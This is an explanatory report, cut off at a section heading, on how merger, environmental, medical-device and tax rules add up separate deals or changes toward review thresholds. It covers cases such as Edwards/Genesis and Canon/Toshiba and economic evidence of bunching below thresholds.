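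When a buyer signs a letter of intent to acquire assets, it must also count any others that it acquired from the same seller in the previous 180 days, or that it agreed to acquire in that period and still expects to acquire. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation of voting securities, assets and non-corporate interests* excludes assets that the buyer has since sold and those whose purchase was already subject to the act.

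The table shows how these rules apply to two purchases by Alder, each worth $80 million. It assumes that values stay the same, the companies are large enough, no exemption applies and Alder is not trying to avoid a filing.

| First purchase | Second purchase | Amount counted | Must Alder file before the second purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stake in Birch | More Birch shares three years later, still a minority | $160 million | Yes |
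| Factory from Birch | Another factory from Birch four months later | $160 million | Yes |
| Factory from Birch | Another factory from Birch eight months later | $80 million | No |
| Minority stake in Birch | Factory from Birch | $160 million | Yes |
| Factory from Birch | Minority stake in Birch | $80 million | No |
| All of one Birch subsidiary | All of another Birch subsidiary, negotiated separately | $80 million | No |
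| Factory from Birch | Factory from one of Birch's competitors | $80 million | No |

In the fourth and fifth rows, Alder ends up with the same factory and shares, but it has to file only if it buys the shares first. An example in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregate total amount of voting securities and assets* confirms this odd result. The likely reason is that shares in Birch are still an interest in Birch after Alder buys them, while a factory that Alder has bought no longer belongs to Birch. The 180-day rule is an exception to that logic, but only when one asset purchase follows another.

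The same logic applies to subsidiaries. In 2021, a lawyer asked the FTC whether a client had to wait before buying another subsidiary from the same seller. An FTC staff member replied that earlier purchases of whole subsidiaries do not count unless the parties negotiated them together or arranged them to avoid filing (Shaffer, 2021). Deals with different sellers are separate even if they are related, according to The Global Legal Post.

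### Deals arranged to avoid a filing

A seller with many subsidiaries could exploit this gap by selling them one at a time. Rule 801.90 in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Transactions or devices for avoidance*, covers that case. Under the rule, the agencies disregard any transaction or device that parties use to avoid the act, and apply the act to the substance of the deal.

In the rule's example, one owner has a chain of 20 hardware stores, each a separate company. The owner agrees to sell them all to one buyer, but the two sign five contracts of $12 million each, covering four stores apiece, and complete them on five successive days. Each contract falls below the example's threshold of $50 million, before adjustment for inflation. The 180-day rule does not apply because the buyer is acquiring companies rather than assets. Since the only apparent reason for five contracts is to avoid a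 filing, the agencies treat them as one sale of $60 million.

FTC staff use a "but for" test to decide whether parties structured a deal to avoid merger notification. They ask whether the parties would have chosen the same structure if they had not had to file and wait. A structure fails the test if the parties chose it to avoid or delay the filing, but passes if they chose it for an unrelated tax benefit and it happened to make a filing unnecessary.

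The staff advised in 2003 that a large special dividend paid to a company's owners before a sale could never count as an avoidance device, even if it left the company too small for the sale to require a filing. They later withdrew that advice because the reasons for a payment can be more complicated, but they do not presume that a special dividend is improper.

To establish a violation, the agencies must prove purpose and also show that the deal was reportable once they disregard the device. Purpose helps determine which steps to count together, and the ordinary threshold then applies to the total.

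### Edwards and Genesis

In the most recent case, Edwards Lifesciences, a California medical device company, was negotiating to buy both JC Medical and JenaValve. They were the only two companies running American clinical trials of a replacement valve that doctors insert through a catheter to treat a leaking aortic valve. JC Medical and its owner, Genesis MedTech of Singapore, did not know about the talks with JenaValve.

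According to the Justice Department's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), Edwards worried that a merger review would delay its purchase of JC Medical, so it wanted to keep the price below the threshold, then $119.5 million. But Genesis valued JC Medical at $125 million to $150 million and refused to accept a price below the threshold.

In April 2024, JC Medical suggested that Edwards pay $115 million for the company and separately invest $10 million to $35 million in Genesis. It sent Edwards a term sheet for each part and an email making clear that both were part of a single transaction.

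Edwards agreed to buy JC Medical and completed the purchase on July 22, 2024. It paid $115 million and promised later payments that it valued at about $1.8 million. The next day it agreed to buy JenaValve. On August 9 it paid $25 million for nonvoting shares in Genesis.

Cooley's *FTC Secures Record $12 Million Penalty for HSR Violation* explains that the ordinary rules count voting shares and assets, so they did not add the $25 million Edwards paid for nonvoting shares in Genesis. If Edwards had bought voting shares instead, both payments would have counted. Without the $25 million, the total was $116.8 million, $2.7 million below the threshold.

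The government argued that the investment was partly a disguised payment for JC Medical. The price would have exceeded the threshold if more than $2.7 million of the $25 million investment, or about 11%, counted toward the purchase.

Much of the evidence came from the companies' own messages. Edwards told JenaValve that the JC Medical deal had avoided review because it was "below the threshold! Intentional[.]" According to a court opinion that Cooley cites, JC Medical's chief executive had suggested that if the filing made a higher price unacceptable, Edwards could make up the difference by investing in Genesis.

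These messages leave little doubt about why the parties kept the stated price low. They are weaker evidence of how much of the investment was part of the price. If the Genesis shares were worth the $25 million Edwards paid for them, the investment added nothing to what it paid for JC Medical. The complaint does not estimate the shares' value. It relies on statements that the investment was part of the deal and on Genesis's earlier refusal to accept a lower price without it.

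The FTC had made its view of such arrangements clear on July 30, 2024, between Edwards's two payments, when Shaffer (2024) told another inquirer that dividing a price between voting and nonvoting shares to avoid reporting a deal would violate Rule 801.90.

The government announced a settlement on July 13, 2026, the day it filed the complaint. Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million, which the FTC called the largest penalty ever for failing to file. At the maximum of $53,088 a day for 721 days, each company could have owed about $38 million, so the combined $12 million was about 16% of the maximum for both.

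For five years, Edwards must also notify the FTC before buying any interest in a company that sells or is testing such a valve in the United States. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains that this duty applies even to deals below the ordinary threshold.

Both companies deny breaking the law, and the settlement includes no admission. "We maintain that Edwards complied with the requirements of the law," a spokesperson told MedTech Dive. Genesis did not reply to the publication's questions. Because the case settled, no court has decided whether the two payments should have been added together.

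At the FTC's request, a federal court blocked the second purchase, JenaValve, in January 2026, and Edwards abandoned the deal. By then Edwards had owned JC Medical for 18 months.

### Canon and Toshiba

Cooley counts only one earlier penalty case under Rule 801.90 this century, which arose from Toshiba's sale of its medical equipment subsidiary to Canon. Toshiba was in financial trouble and wanted to record the proceeds before its financial year ended on March 31, 2016, which left no time for merger reviews.

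Toshiba sold all the subsidiary's existing voting shares to a newly created company for $900. It sold Canon a single nonvoting share, plus options to acquire control later, for about $6.1 billion. Neither purchase was reportable. Canon then filed a merger notification, waited for clearance and exercised the options in December, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

Canon went through a merger review, but Toshiba had received its money and given up the business nine months earlier. FTC staff objected that if the review had found the deal unlawful, the agencies would have had no effective way to stop it. They accepted that Toshiba may have had a legitimate reason to want the money quickly, but did not consider that a defense, because Toshiba could get the money by March 31 only by delaying the filing. In 2019 each company paid $2.5 million to settle.

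The European Commission had approved the merger without conditions in September 2016. In June 2019 it fined Canon €28 million, half for failing to notify on time and half for starting to carry out the merger before approval. The Commission treated the sale to the temporary owner and the later exercise of the options as one merger, because the first step contributed to Canon's lasting control of the business. Canon appealed, and the EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2022.

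The European reasoning is closer to a dependence test. The Commission had to show that Canon was at least negligent, but it did not have to prove that anyone chose the structure to delay a filing. A company that used the same arrangement for an unrelated tax reason could defend itself in the United States, but would probably still lose in Europe.

The American agencies raised the same concern about a payment of similar size in November 2025. Novo Nordisk had offered to buy Metsera, a developer of weight-loss drugs, and to pay $6 billion before any merger review. The FTC warned both companies that they could not divide an acquisition into steps and leave the filing until the end. Metsera sold itself to Pfizer instead, under an agreement that had already been through review.

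### When avoiding a filing is lawful

A buyer may lawfully keep a deal small to avoid a filing. HSF Kramer gives the example of two companies that set a price just below the threshold for that reason. This does not break the rule, because the buyer has actually bought less than the law requires it to report. FTC staff take the same view of an investor who buys shares on the open market and stops just short of the threshold. Both cases resemble the developer who builds 99 units and stops. Genesis, by contrast, allegedly recovered through the investment what it had given up in the price.

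HSF Kramer also defends a purchase in two stages. The buyer first acquires shares worth less than the threshold, then files, and neither receives nor pays for the rest until the agencies have cleared the deal. The parties planned the whole purchase from the beginning, so a plan test would treat the two stages as one. But the agencies can still stop the buyer before it crosses the threshold. Canon's payment in March 2016 would have prevented them from doing so.

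In a third, harder example, two companies each take 49% of a new venture, an outsider takes 2%, and the venture buys a business. Nobody holds half, so the venture has no parent, and because it has no balance sheet yet, it may be too small to require a filing. HSF Kramer considers this lawful if the two companies really intend to leave the outsider in place. Under the "but for" test, however, the 2% stake is an avoidance device if they created it only to escape a filing. It is then unclear what the agencies should treat as the substance of the deal, since the outsider does own the 2%.

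Such a venture would be unlawful if the buyer had arranged in advance to acquire its partners' shares. In 1987 Beazer, a British construction company, bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, an American chemical and construction company, when the threshold was $15 million. It then formed a partnership with two financial institutions to buy more. Nobody held half of the partnership, but Beazer had made such an arrangement. It paid $760,000 in 1992 to settle charges that the partnership was a device to avoid filing.

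In several cases from 1988, investors had investment banks buy and hold shares for them. Under their agreements, either side could later force a transfer of the shares to the investor. The government argued that the banks were merely agents and that the investors therefore already held the shares. Donald Trump paid $750,000 to settle one of these cases.

HSF Kramer draws several warning signs from the cases, including an intermediary with no real stake in the purchase, full payment before the filing, and ownership that changes again soon after clearance. It also lists a series of steps that would have required a filing if combined, but does not treat this sign as decisive, because a buyer may lawfully build up a stake and pause below the threshold.

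Leckerman, Wyant and colleagues (2026), from another law firm, are more cautious. In *Analyzing Whether an HSR Filing Is Necessary*, they recommend avoiding any price or timing that the agencies might see as an attempt to stay below the threshold, mostly because defending even a lawful structure may cost more than it saves. They also describe the case of Sara Lee, which did not split its purchase but paid $3.1 million after the government accused it of avoiding a filing by undervaluing the shoe-care business it was buying.

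All these cases settled, so judges have done far less to define the purpose test here than in tax law. Companies therefore depend heavily on the FTC staff's interpretations, but the staff have for years declined to advise whether a particular deal violates Rule 801.90.

### Many small purchases

Rule 801.90 did not allow the FTC to count Edwards's purchases of JC Medical and JenaValve together, because the two companies had different owners. The FTC reviewed the JenaValve deal only because its $945 million price was far above the threshold. A buyer that acquires many small competitors from different owners, a strategy known as a roll-up, may never have to file.

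The European Union and Australia both add up some series of purchases without requiring proof that anyone split them on purpose. The EU's merger regulation treats two or more deals between the same parties within two years as a single merger on the date of the last deal. If a retailer buys a competitor's German stores one year and its French stores the next, the revenue of both sets of stores counts toward the thresholds, even if nobody had planned the second sale at the time of the first.

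This rule is broader than the American ones because its window is longer and it covers whole subsidiaries as well as assets. But it applies only to repeat deals between the same parties, so it does not cover a roll-up of companies with different owners. EU law also treats deals that depend on each other as one, but purchases in a roll-up are usually independent. The European Court of Justice held in *Towercast* (2023) that a national authority may examine an unreported purchase afterward if the buyer was already dominant.

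Australia's three-year rule, which took effect in January 2026, is designed for roll-ups, so it counts purchases in the same line of business whoever the sellers were. When the regime began, a buyer had to notify a deal if the combined group had at least A$200 million in annual Australian revenue and the target had at least A$50 million. The revenue of the earlier targets counts toward the A$50 million. For a buyer that already has A$500 million in revenue, the threshold for the target is only A$10 million.

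Suppose a group with A$300 million in revenue buys a chain of veterinary clinics every four months, each from a different owner and with revenue of A$8 million. After six purchases, the chains' combined revenue is A$48 million. The seventh would bring it to A$56 million, so the group must notify the Australian regulator before completing that purchase. A group with revenue of A$500 million would have to notify the second purchase. Under the EU and American rules, the purchases would not be added together.

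The Australian rule can also aggregate purchases that have little to do with each other. It disregards geography, so a clinic in Perth counts together with one in Sydney, although no pet owner would choose between them. This error does fairly little harm, because the buyer must notify the regulator but may still complete the deal if it raises no concerns.

The American agencies' 2023 merger guidelines allow them to examine a whole series of acquisitions when deciding whether a merger is unlawful, if the company is following a pattern or strategy. The FTC's current chair, Andrew Ferguson, kept the guidelines in force in February 2025. In 2023 the FTC sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners and its private equity backer, Welsh Carson, over the purchase of more than a dozen practices in Texas. A judge dismissed Welsh Carson from the case in 2024 but allowed the case against U.S. Anesthesia Partners to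 continue. Welsh Carson later accepted limits on its investments in the field.

That approach works only after the agencies find out about the purchases. The notification form requires a buyer to list certain acquisitions from the previous five years in the same line of business, but a buyer whose purchases all stay below the threshold never fills in the form. By the time anyone complains, the buyer may have merged a dozen businesses that a court would find hard to separate. Studies suggest that some mergers below the threshold reduce competition.

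The government may require more notice of home purchases. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the agencies to review large investors' purchases of single-family homes, including series of purchases. The March request for comment includes a question about removing exemptions for real estate, which would give the agencies notice of more of these deals. But purchases from different sellers would still not be added together, so an investor buying one house at a time would remain far below the threshold.

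### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

A buyer can also obtain much of a company's value without acquiring it, by hiring its key employees and licensing its technology in an "acquihire". According to a letter to Nvidia from US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026), the chipmaker agreed on December 24, 2025 to pay $20 billion for a nonexclusive license to the designs of Groq, a startup making chips that run AI models, and to hire many of Groq's key employees, including its chief executive. Groq remained a separate company and continued to run a cloud service.

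The companies did not file. FTC staff have long held that a nonexclusive license is not an asset under the HSR rules because the owner can still use the technology and license it to others. Hiring people is not an acquisition either. So none of Nvidia's payment counted toward the threshold, even though it was about 150 times as large.

This is mainly relabelling, because adding the two steps together, a license and a set of job offers, makes no difference if the law values both at zero. Splitting may still be involved in some of these deals. Cooley notes that buyers often also acquire nonvoting shares, as Edwards did, so the agencies could argue that the payment for those shares was really for something reportable.

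Whether Rule 801.90 applies depends partly on why the companies chose this form. The FTC's top antitrust official said in March 2026 that some of these deals appear designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). If so, they fail the "but for" test, but the agencies would still have to show that each deal was in substance a reportable acquisition.

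HSF Kramer argues that it usually is not, because the buyer has no hidden agent and no plan to take over the company later, and Groq can still license its technology to Nvidia's competitors. The senators reply that this freedom is worth much less once the engineers who would improve the technology have left. HSF Kramer accepts that a license may be exclusive in practice, for example if the licensor dissolves after granting it. The hard cases are those in which the company survives but can no longer compete.

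Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC was starting to look closely at acquihires and might issue guidance, according to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026). In the March request, the agencies said they were concerned about deals that leave a company in existence "but not competitively viable". They asked whether the current rules adequately cover licenses and acquihires, and which investment strategies let buyers evade filing. They also asked about convertible securities, which an investor can buy without filing and later exchange for voting shares.

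The FTC has changed what counts as an acquisition before. In 2013 it began to treat some exclusive licenses of drug patents as reportable, even if the owner kept limited rights, and an appeals court upheld that rule. A similar rule for acquihires would need a workable line between taking over a business and hiring a few good engineers. A test of whether the seller can still compete fits the concern well, but the parties would have to predict the answer before they could know whether to file.

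The request drew more than 50 comments by the May 26 deadline, according to Haynes Boone's *HSR Update* (2026). The FTC told the Fifth Circuit that it aimed to publish any proposed rule by the end of 2026, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update*. In a separate dispute before that court, the FTC is appealing a February ruling that struck down a longer notification form for exceeding the agency's authority. The court paused the appeal until December 31, according to Gibson Dunn's *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule* (2026).

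The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal to avoid review and has sent the company a formal request for information, according to a New York Times report summarized in The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. The department could seek fines if it finds a violation.

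## Unlinked changes measured from a fixed baseline

Most of the rules described so far require a link between the steps. A court considers a road and timber sales together because they depend on each other, or a merger and a stock sale together because the parties planned both. Even Australia's three-year merger rule, which doesn't require a plan, counts only purchases by one buyer in one line of business. But small changes can add up without such a link. Each may make sense without the others, different people may make them, and the total may be something nobody intended.

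Suppose a law requires a review whenever a change raises a plant's emissions by more than 5%. Over the years the operator makes ten changes, each for its own reason, and each raises emissions by 4%. If officials compare each change with the state just before it, they find a 4% rise every time and never conduct a review. But the rises compound, so after ten changes emissions are about 48% above the original level (1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48).

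If officials instead measure each change from the original level, the second 4% increase crosses the threshold because the total rise is about 8% (1.04 × 1.04 = 1.0816). They do not have to prove a plan or motive. The table shows how the result depends on the baseline, assuming officials approve every change they review.

| Officials compare the plant after each change with | Changes that need a review | Rise that officials see at the tenth change |
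|---|---|---|
| Its state just before the change | None | 4% |
| Its original state | Nine, from the second onward | 48% |
| Its state at the last review, or its original state if there has been none | Five: the second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth | 8% |
| Its lowest level in the past three years, if the changes come four years apart | None | 4% |

Comparing with the original state catches the whole rise, but after the second change the operator needs a review for every further increase, however small. Comparing with the last review burdens the operator less, but no official sees a rise of more than about 8%. American law has used several versions of these comparisons.

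### Effects from every source

Until 2025, federal environmental rules came closest to counting every contribution to a harm. The 1978 regulations under NEPA required agencies to consider a project's cumulative effects. Paterson recounts that these were the project's effects added to those of "other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable actions", whoever carried them out. The actions only had to affect the same environment. For example, an agency reviewing a timber sale that would slightly muddy a river also had to consider the farms, roads and earlier sales that muddied it.

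In 2018, for example, a federal court ordered the State Department to study the greenhouse gas emissions of the Keystone XL oil pipeline together with those of Alberta Clipper, another pipeline from Canada. The department did so in a further impact statement in 2019. A dependence test would probably not have grouped the two pipelines, since each could carry oil without the other.

The rule set no numerical threshold and no look-back window. Past actions counted however old they were, so an agency could not use an already damaged river as the baseline. But the rule only required agencies to study the total impact. An agency could find that a project added a small amount to a large problem and approve it, and the next agency could do the same. The rule also put the burden on whoever needed a permit, who had to wait while officials studied harm that others had mostly caused, using data that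 others held.

The White House council that wrote the definition dropped it in 2020, restored it in 2022 and repealed it with the rest of its regulations in 2025. Agencies may still study the combined effects of separate projects, but after *Seven County* courts can rarely require it.

Paterson argues that the statute itself still requires such a study, because its opening sections commit the government to preventing long-term environmental damage, which usually comes from many actions together. That is a fair reading of the law's purpose but hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's decision. *Kleppe*, the coal-mining case, covers only proposals pending at the same time, so it would not apply to changes proposed one at a time.

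### Medical devices and the last version cleared

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts more narrowly, covering only one manufacturer's changes to one device. Before selling many kinds of medical device, a manufacturer must file a 510(k) notification showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. It must file again before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or a major change in the device's intended use. The manufacturer initially decides for itself whether a change requires a new filing.

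FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) advises manufacturers to compare the changed device with the version in their most recently cleared 510(k), even if they have modified it several times since. They may make several changes without filing a new 510(k), but should file when the cumulative effect crosses the threshold. FDA had already recommended this baseline on an older web page.

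Suppose a manufacturer makes the wall of a tube 4% thinner ten times. Each version is nearly as strong as the one before, but the last has a wall about a third thinner than the original. A manufacturer who compares only neighboring versions may never notice a problem, while one who follows the guidance will compare the last version with the tube FDA cleared.

If a manufacturer makes several changes at once, it should assess each one separately and then all of them together. The guidance also leaves little room for offsetting one change against another, such as a weaker casing against a better battery. A significant effect counts whether it is good or bad, so a manufacturer that intends a change to make a device much safer will probably have to file too.

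When FDA clears a new version, that version becomes the baseline for measuring later changes. A manufacturer could use this to hide earlier changes by filing for something minor and letting everything else pass into the new baseline. FDA therefore expects the new filing to describe other changes made since the last clearance, including those that did not need their own filing. It does not expect details that the first filing would have left out, such as the individual resistors on a circuit board, so changes at that level can become part of the baseline without FDA seeing them.

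The larger weakness is that the manufacturer decides whether the total change is significant, and it saves time and money by deciding that it is not. It must document its decision not to file, and FDA inspectors can demand the records, but the device may have been on sale for years before they do. The guidance is not binding, although the regulation behind it is.

A stricter rule would be expensive. When FDA first tried to replace its 1997 guidance in 2011, manufacturers objected that the new version would multiply the number of filings. Congress withdrew the new version by statute in 2012, according to Sidley's *US FDA Issues Final Guidance on Changes Related to Cleared* (2017). The current guidance reduces the delay by letting manufacturers immediately adopt minor changes that do not depend on one awaiting clearance. Separate guidance covers software, and FDA can approve some planned changes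 to AI devices in advance.

### Recent increases and decreases at a plant

The Clean Air Act requires operators of large industrial plants to get a permit before making a "major modification". In areas that meet national air standards, the permit sets limits based on the best available pollution controls. Those controls can be costly, so operators have a reason to keep each project small.

*Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality* (eCFR) sets out a two-step test. If a project alone causes a significant increase in emissions, the operator calculates the net increase for the whole plant by adding other recent increases and subtracting recent decreases. Recent changes are those that occur between five years before construction begins and the date the new emissions start. The project needs a major permit only if the net increase is also significant.

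This five-year count does very little to prevent splitting, though it resembles a rule against it. Suppose an increase is significant at 40 tons a year, and an operator carries out six unrelated projects in five years that add 30 tons each. None reaches 40 tons, so the operator never gets to the second step, and the plant adds 180 tons without a major permit. The state may require a minor permit for each project, but those permits have looser rules.

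The count is more useful to an operator who wants to avoid a permit. Suppose a project adds 60 tons, and two years ago the operator closed a boiler that emitted 35 tons. The net increase is 25 tons, so the project avoids major review. Earlier increases matter only because they offset earlier reductions like this one. If the operator had also added 20 tons elsewhere in the plant, the net increase would be 45 tons and the project would need a permit.

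A decrease earns credit only if it is enforceable and matters about as much for public health as the increase it offsets. An increase or decrease also drops out of the count if officials relied on it in issuing an earlier permit that is still in effect. This prevents an operator from using one boiler closure to justify two projects. The earlier permit resets the count only partially, because changes that officials did not rely on remain in it.

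### Which plant projects belong together

The five-year count rarely catches small projects, so preventing splitting depends mostly on how "project" is defined. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018), operators should combine activities that are "substantially related", which usually means they have a strong technical or economic connection. Two changes that could each operate alone may still qualify if one would lose much of its benefit without the other. Joint planning and closeness in time are evidence of a connection, but timing alone is not enough.

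EPA presumes that activities three or more years apart are separate. Evidence of a single investment program carried out in phases can overcome the presumption. EPA chose three years partly because companies plan major work in cycles, and one commenter had reported that electric utilities schedule large turbine shutdowns every four to five years. A utility that upgraded something at every shutdown would therefore benefit from the presumption each time without delaying any work.

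EPA once came close to counting unlinked changes. In a 1993 memorandum about a 3M research site in Minnesota, it said that officials could consider the site's expected research activity as a whole, even if 3M had conceived and funded each project separately, because all the projects served the plant's "overall basic purpose". EPA later rejected that reasoning, since almost everything a company does at a plant supports its aim of making a profit.

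The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected to the narrower test. The act covers "any physical change" that increases emissions, and in 2006 an appeals court had held that EPA must apply the law to anything within an ordinary meaning of those words. The group argued that several nominally separate changes could fit such a meaning even if they were not substantially related. In 2010 EPA was persuaded enough to propose revoking the test it had announced the year before. In 2018 it kept the test, reasoning that people do not ordinarily call several unrelated changes one change.

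EPA's answer is convincing as a point about language, but it leaves the six 30-ton projects outside major review. State and local agencies, which issue most of these permits, may use their own interpretation of "project".

An operator can also gain by combining activities. EPA (2020) revised the first step so that an operator now adds up both the increases and the decreases within a project. An operator who defines a project broadly enough to include the closure of an old boiler may never reach the second step. EPA had said in 2018 that this worried it less than splitting, because it might encourage operators to look for reductions they would not otherwise make. That is true of some reductions, but an operator may also claim credit for a boiler that was about to close anyway. EPA proposed revising the rules again in 2024 but withdrew the proposal in July 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA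 Withdraws Pollution-Accounting Proposal, Leaving Permit Math Mostly Alone* (2025).

### A limit on the total

Two other parts of the same program limit the total, so there is no need to decide which changes belong together. An operator can accept a limit on the whole plant's emissions of a pollutant. As long as the plant complies, the ordinary definition of a major modification does not apply to that pollutant, and the operator can make changes without arguing about whether they are related.

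The other part covers the air of a whole area. Officials establish the concentration of a pollutant at a baseline date and allow it to rise by only a fixed amount, called an increment. Emissions from different plants use up the same increment, even if the plants' owners have no connection to each other. Of the rules in the four fields, this one comes closest to using a true fixed baseline.

The system is also difficult to run. Stensvaag (2011), in *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, describes baselines, increments and ceilings as simple in theory but complicated by how Congress and EPA drafted and interpreted them over 30 years. The system can also be unfair to latecomers. If earlier plants have used most of an increment, a new plant whose emissions are no worse than theirs may face strict conditions or be refused a permit.

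### Three years of changes in ownership

Section 382 of the Internal Revenue Code adds up changes in a company's ownership made by different people, whether or not they planned them together. A company that has lost money can usually deduct its losses from later profits, so a profitable buyer might want a failed company just for its losses. Section 382 restricts the deduction after an "ownership change". Each year, the company can then generally use old losses only up to its value just before the change multiplied by an interest rate that the government publishes. If a company is worth $10 million, has $50 million of losses and the rate is 3%, it can use only $300,000 of the losses a year.

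An ownership change occurs when shareholders with at least 5% of the company have increased their holdings by a total of more than 50 percentage points within three years. The company measures each shareholder's increase from that shareholder's lowest holding in the period, then adds up the increases. The purchases count whether or not they are related, according to the IRS's *Definition of ownership change under section 382* (2013).

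One of the regulation's examples shows how this can exaggerate a change. A owns 50% of a company, and B and C own 25% each. A sells shares to B, leaving A with 20% and B with 55%. A year later A buys all of C's shares and rises to 45%. B has gained 30 points and A has gained 25 from its lowest holding, so the total is 55 points, which counts as an ownership change. Yet A owns less than at the beginning, and the combined holding of A and B has risen only from 75% to 100%.

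The three-year window can also produce the opposite error, by failing to combine related purchases. In another example, B buys 40% of a company in January 1988 and C buys 20% in July 1991. The purchases are three and a half years apart, so B's no longer counts and there is no ownership change. This holds even if B knew that C hoped to buy a large stake and the two were regular business partners. A plan test might well have combined the purchases, but this rule never combines those made more than three years apart.

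Shareholders with less than 5% generally count as one group, and the company can ignore trading among them. Without this exception, a listed company would have to track every sale of its shares. But on its own, the exception would also let a group of buyers take over a company through small purchases. IRS regulations therefore count buyers as one if they have an understanding to make a coordinated purchase. In one example, 15 investors recruited by a company's managers buy 4% each, and together they cause an ownership change of 60 percentage points. Without an understanding, the regulations would not treat them as a coordinated group. So although the rule mostly ignores intent, intent matters for purchases just below the 5% limit.

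The rule can be a heavy burden on honest companies because they do not control who buys their shares. An ownership change can happen without the company ever knowing, according to Plante Moran's *How Section 382 can unexpectedly impact NOL carryforwards* (2025). Companies must keep records of their large shareholders for as long as the information might affect their tax. Congress softened the rule by exempting some events unrelated to buying tax losses, such as transfers on death or divorce.

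After an ownership change, the three-year period starts again the next day, so a company that has just passed 50 points does not undergo another ownership change with the next small purchase. The restriction on its old losses from the first change remains.

### Comparing the design choices

The table sets out the main differences. The Clean Air Act row covers only the second step of the test for plant modifications.

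| Rule | Baseline | Period covered | What is added up | Does a review or ownership change reset the count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former NEPA duty | No single date | Past, present and foreseeable future | Effects of everyone's actions | No |
| FDA guidance | Version last cleared | Since that clearance | Combined effect of one manufacturer's changes to a device | Yes |
| Clean Air Act | Earlier emissions | From five years before construction until the new emissions start | Increases minus decreases at one plant | Only for changes that officials relied on in a permit |
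| Section 382 | Each large shareholder's lowest holding | Three years | Increases only | Yes |

A fixed baseline is the best protection against slow change, but it works only if the original state is known. After 30 years the records may be gone, and the original state may no longer be a sensible standard. A fixed date also gives people a reason to inflate the starting figure. If a plant runs unusually hard in its baseline year, its later growth will look smaller.

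Measuring from the lowest point in a period, as section 382 does, defeats that trick, but it also counts the recovery from a temporary dip as an increase. If emissions rules used the same method, a plant that closed for six months of repairs would seem to have added all its emissions when it reopened.

A rolling window requires fewer old records and lets people stop worrying about distant events, but it also allows any change that is slow enough. With a three-year window, the operator in the first example could raise emissions by 4% every 40 months without ever needing a review. The ten changes would take 30 years, so the window works well against someone in a hurry but poorly against gradual growth that nobody is trying to hide.

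The choice between gross and net change depends partly on whether a decrease can make up for an increase. A ton of a pollutant from one chimney may be much like a ton from the next, so subtracting decreases makes some sense. Risks to patients are harder to offset. Net counting also rewards people for reductions they would have made anyway. Gross counting avoids this, but it gives people less reason to reverse a mistake, because the reversal does not lower their total.

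Resetting the count after a review is reasonable if the reviewer has examined everything that went into the total. It spares people from justifying the same changes twice. But a series of reviewers may each approve a modest change without anyone deciding whether the overall change is acceptable. In the first example, five separate reviews would each consider a rise of about 8%.

A law could reduce this problem by using two baselines. It could measure change from the last review to decide when the next one is due, and also require the applicant to report the total change since the beginning. The operator would still need only five reviews, but at the last one officials would see both the latest 8% change and the full 48%. FDA's guidance partly does this by requiring a new filing to describe earlier changes, but only those made since the last clearance.

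## Evidence on how people respond to thresholds

Slow growth can escape review without anyone intending it. Economists have mostly studied how people deliberately change the size of what they do, or the size they declare, because of a threshold. These responses are often large. But most studies can't separate splitting from other ways of staying below the threshold, and there is little research on what happens when a law starts adding steps together.

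### How researchers detect avoidance

Researchers usually look for bunching, an excess of cases just below a threshold and a shortage just above it. They sort cases by size into narrow bands and count the cases in each. They then fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands near the threshold, and extend it across the gap to estimate how many cases each band would have held without the threshold.

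The table applies this to the earlier example of a law that requires review of building projects above 100 units.

| Units in the project | Projects expected from the curve | Actual projects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61–80 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 81–100 | 50 | 85 | +35 |
| 101–120 | 42 | 12 | −30 |
| 121–140 | 35 | 30 | −5 |
| 141–160 | 29 | 29 | 0 |

The 35 extra projects below the threshold match the 35 missing above it, so about 35 developers seem to have responded to the law, by building less or by relabelling some of the work.

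Splitting can make the excess of projects below a threshold larger than the shortage above it. A developer who divides 180 units into two projects of 90 removes one project from above the threshold and adds two below it. But a developer who divides 120 units into three projects of 40 adds none near the threshold, so a researcher who looks only there will miss the split. Some developers also abandon their projects, which makes the shortage larger than the excess. Because these responses can occur together, the counts alone rarely show what each developer did.

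Many thresholds are round numbers, and people tend to choose round sizes anyway, so it can also be hard to tell whether a threshold influenced their choice. The more convincing studies therefore compare behavior before and after a law creates or moves a threshold.

### Public contracts

A Czech reform let public bodies choose which companies to invite to bid for contracts below certain new thresholds, instead of holding an open competition. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that contracts for construction and services, and to a lesser degree goods, then bunched just below the thresholds. Among the manipulated contracts, the probability that the winner was a company with anonymous owners tripled. An official who only wanted to save paperwork would have had no obvious reason to favor such companies.

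The bunching does not show how officials kept contract values below the threshold. If they split one road repair into two contracts, a plan test or a purpose test would treat the two as one. Neither test would apply if they reduced the scope of the repair or recorded a low estimate.

The Forum for Research on Eastern Europe and Emerging Economies (2015) used the same method on Italian contracts and found that one large, government-owned national company did much of the bunching. Local administrations and smaller central buyers seemed to do much less.

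Later Italian research raises doubts about whether avoidance is always harmful. According to the researchers' summary on VoxEU, an economics website, getting around very strict rules might improve procurement as well as allow more abuse. The research found manipulation in administrations led by appointed officials, but not in those led by elected ones. Manipulation reduced the number of bidders, but the works took less time and had fewer delays and cost overruns. When a reform moved the threshold and reduced manipulation, the results got worse. If that finding is right, a strict aggregation rule could have done harm in Italy, because the open procedure above the threshold was part of the problem.

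### Solar farms of 49.9 megawatts

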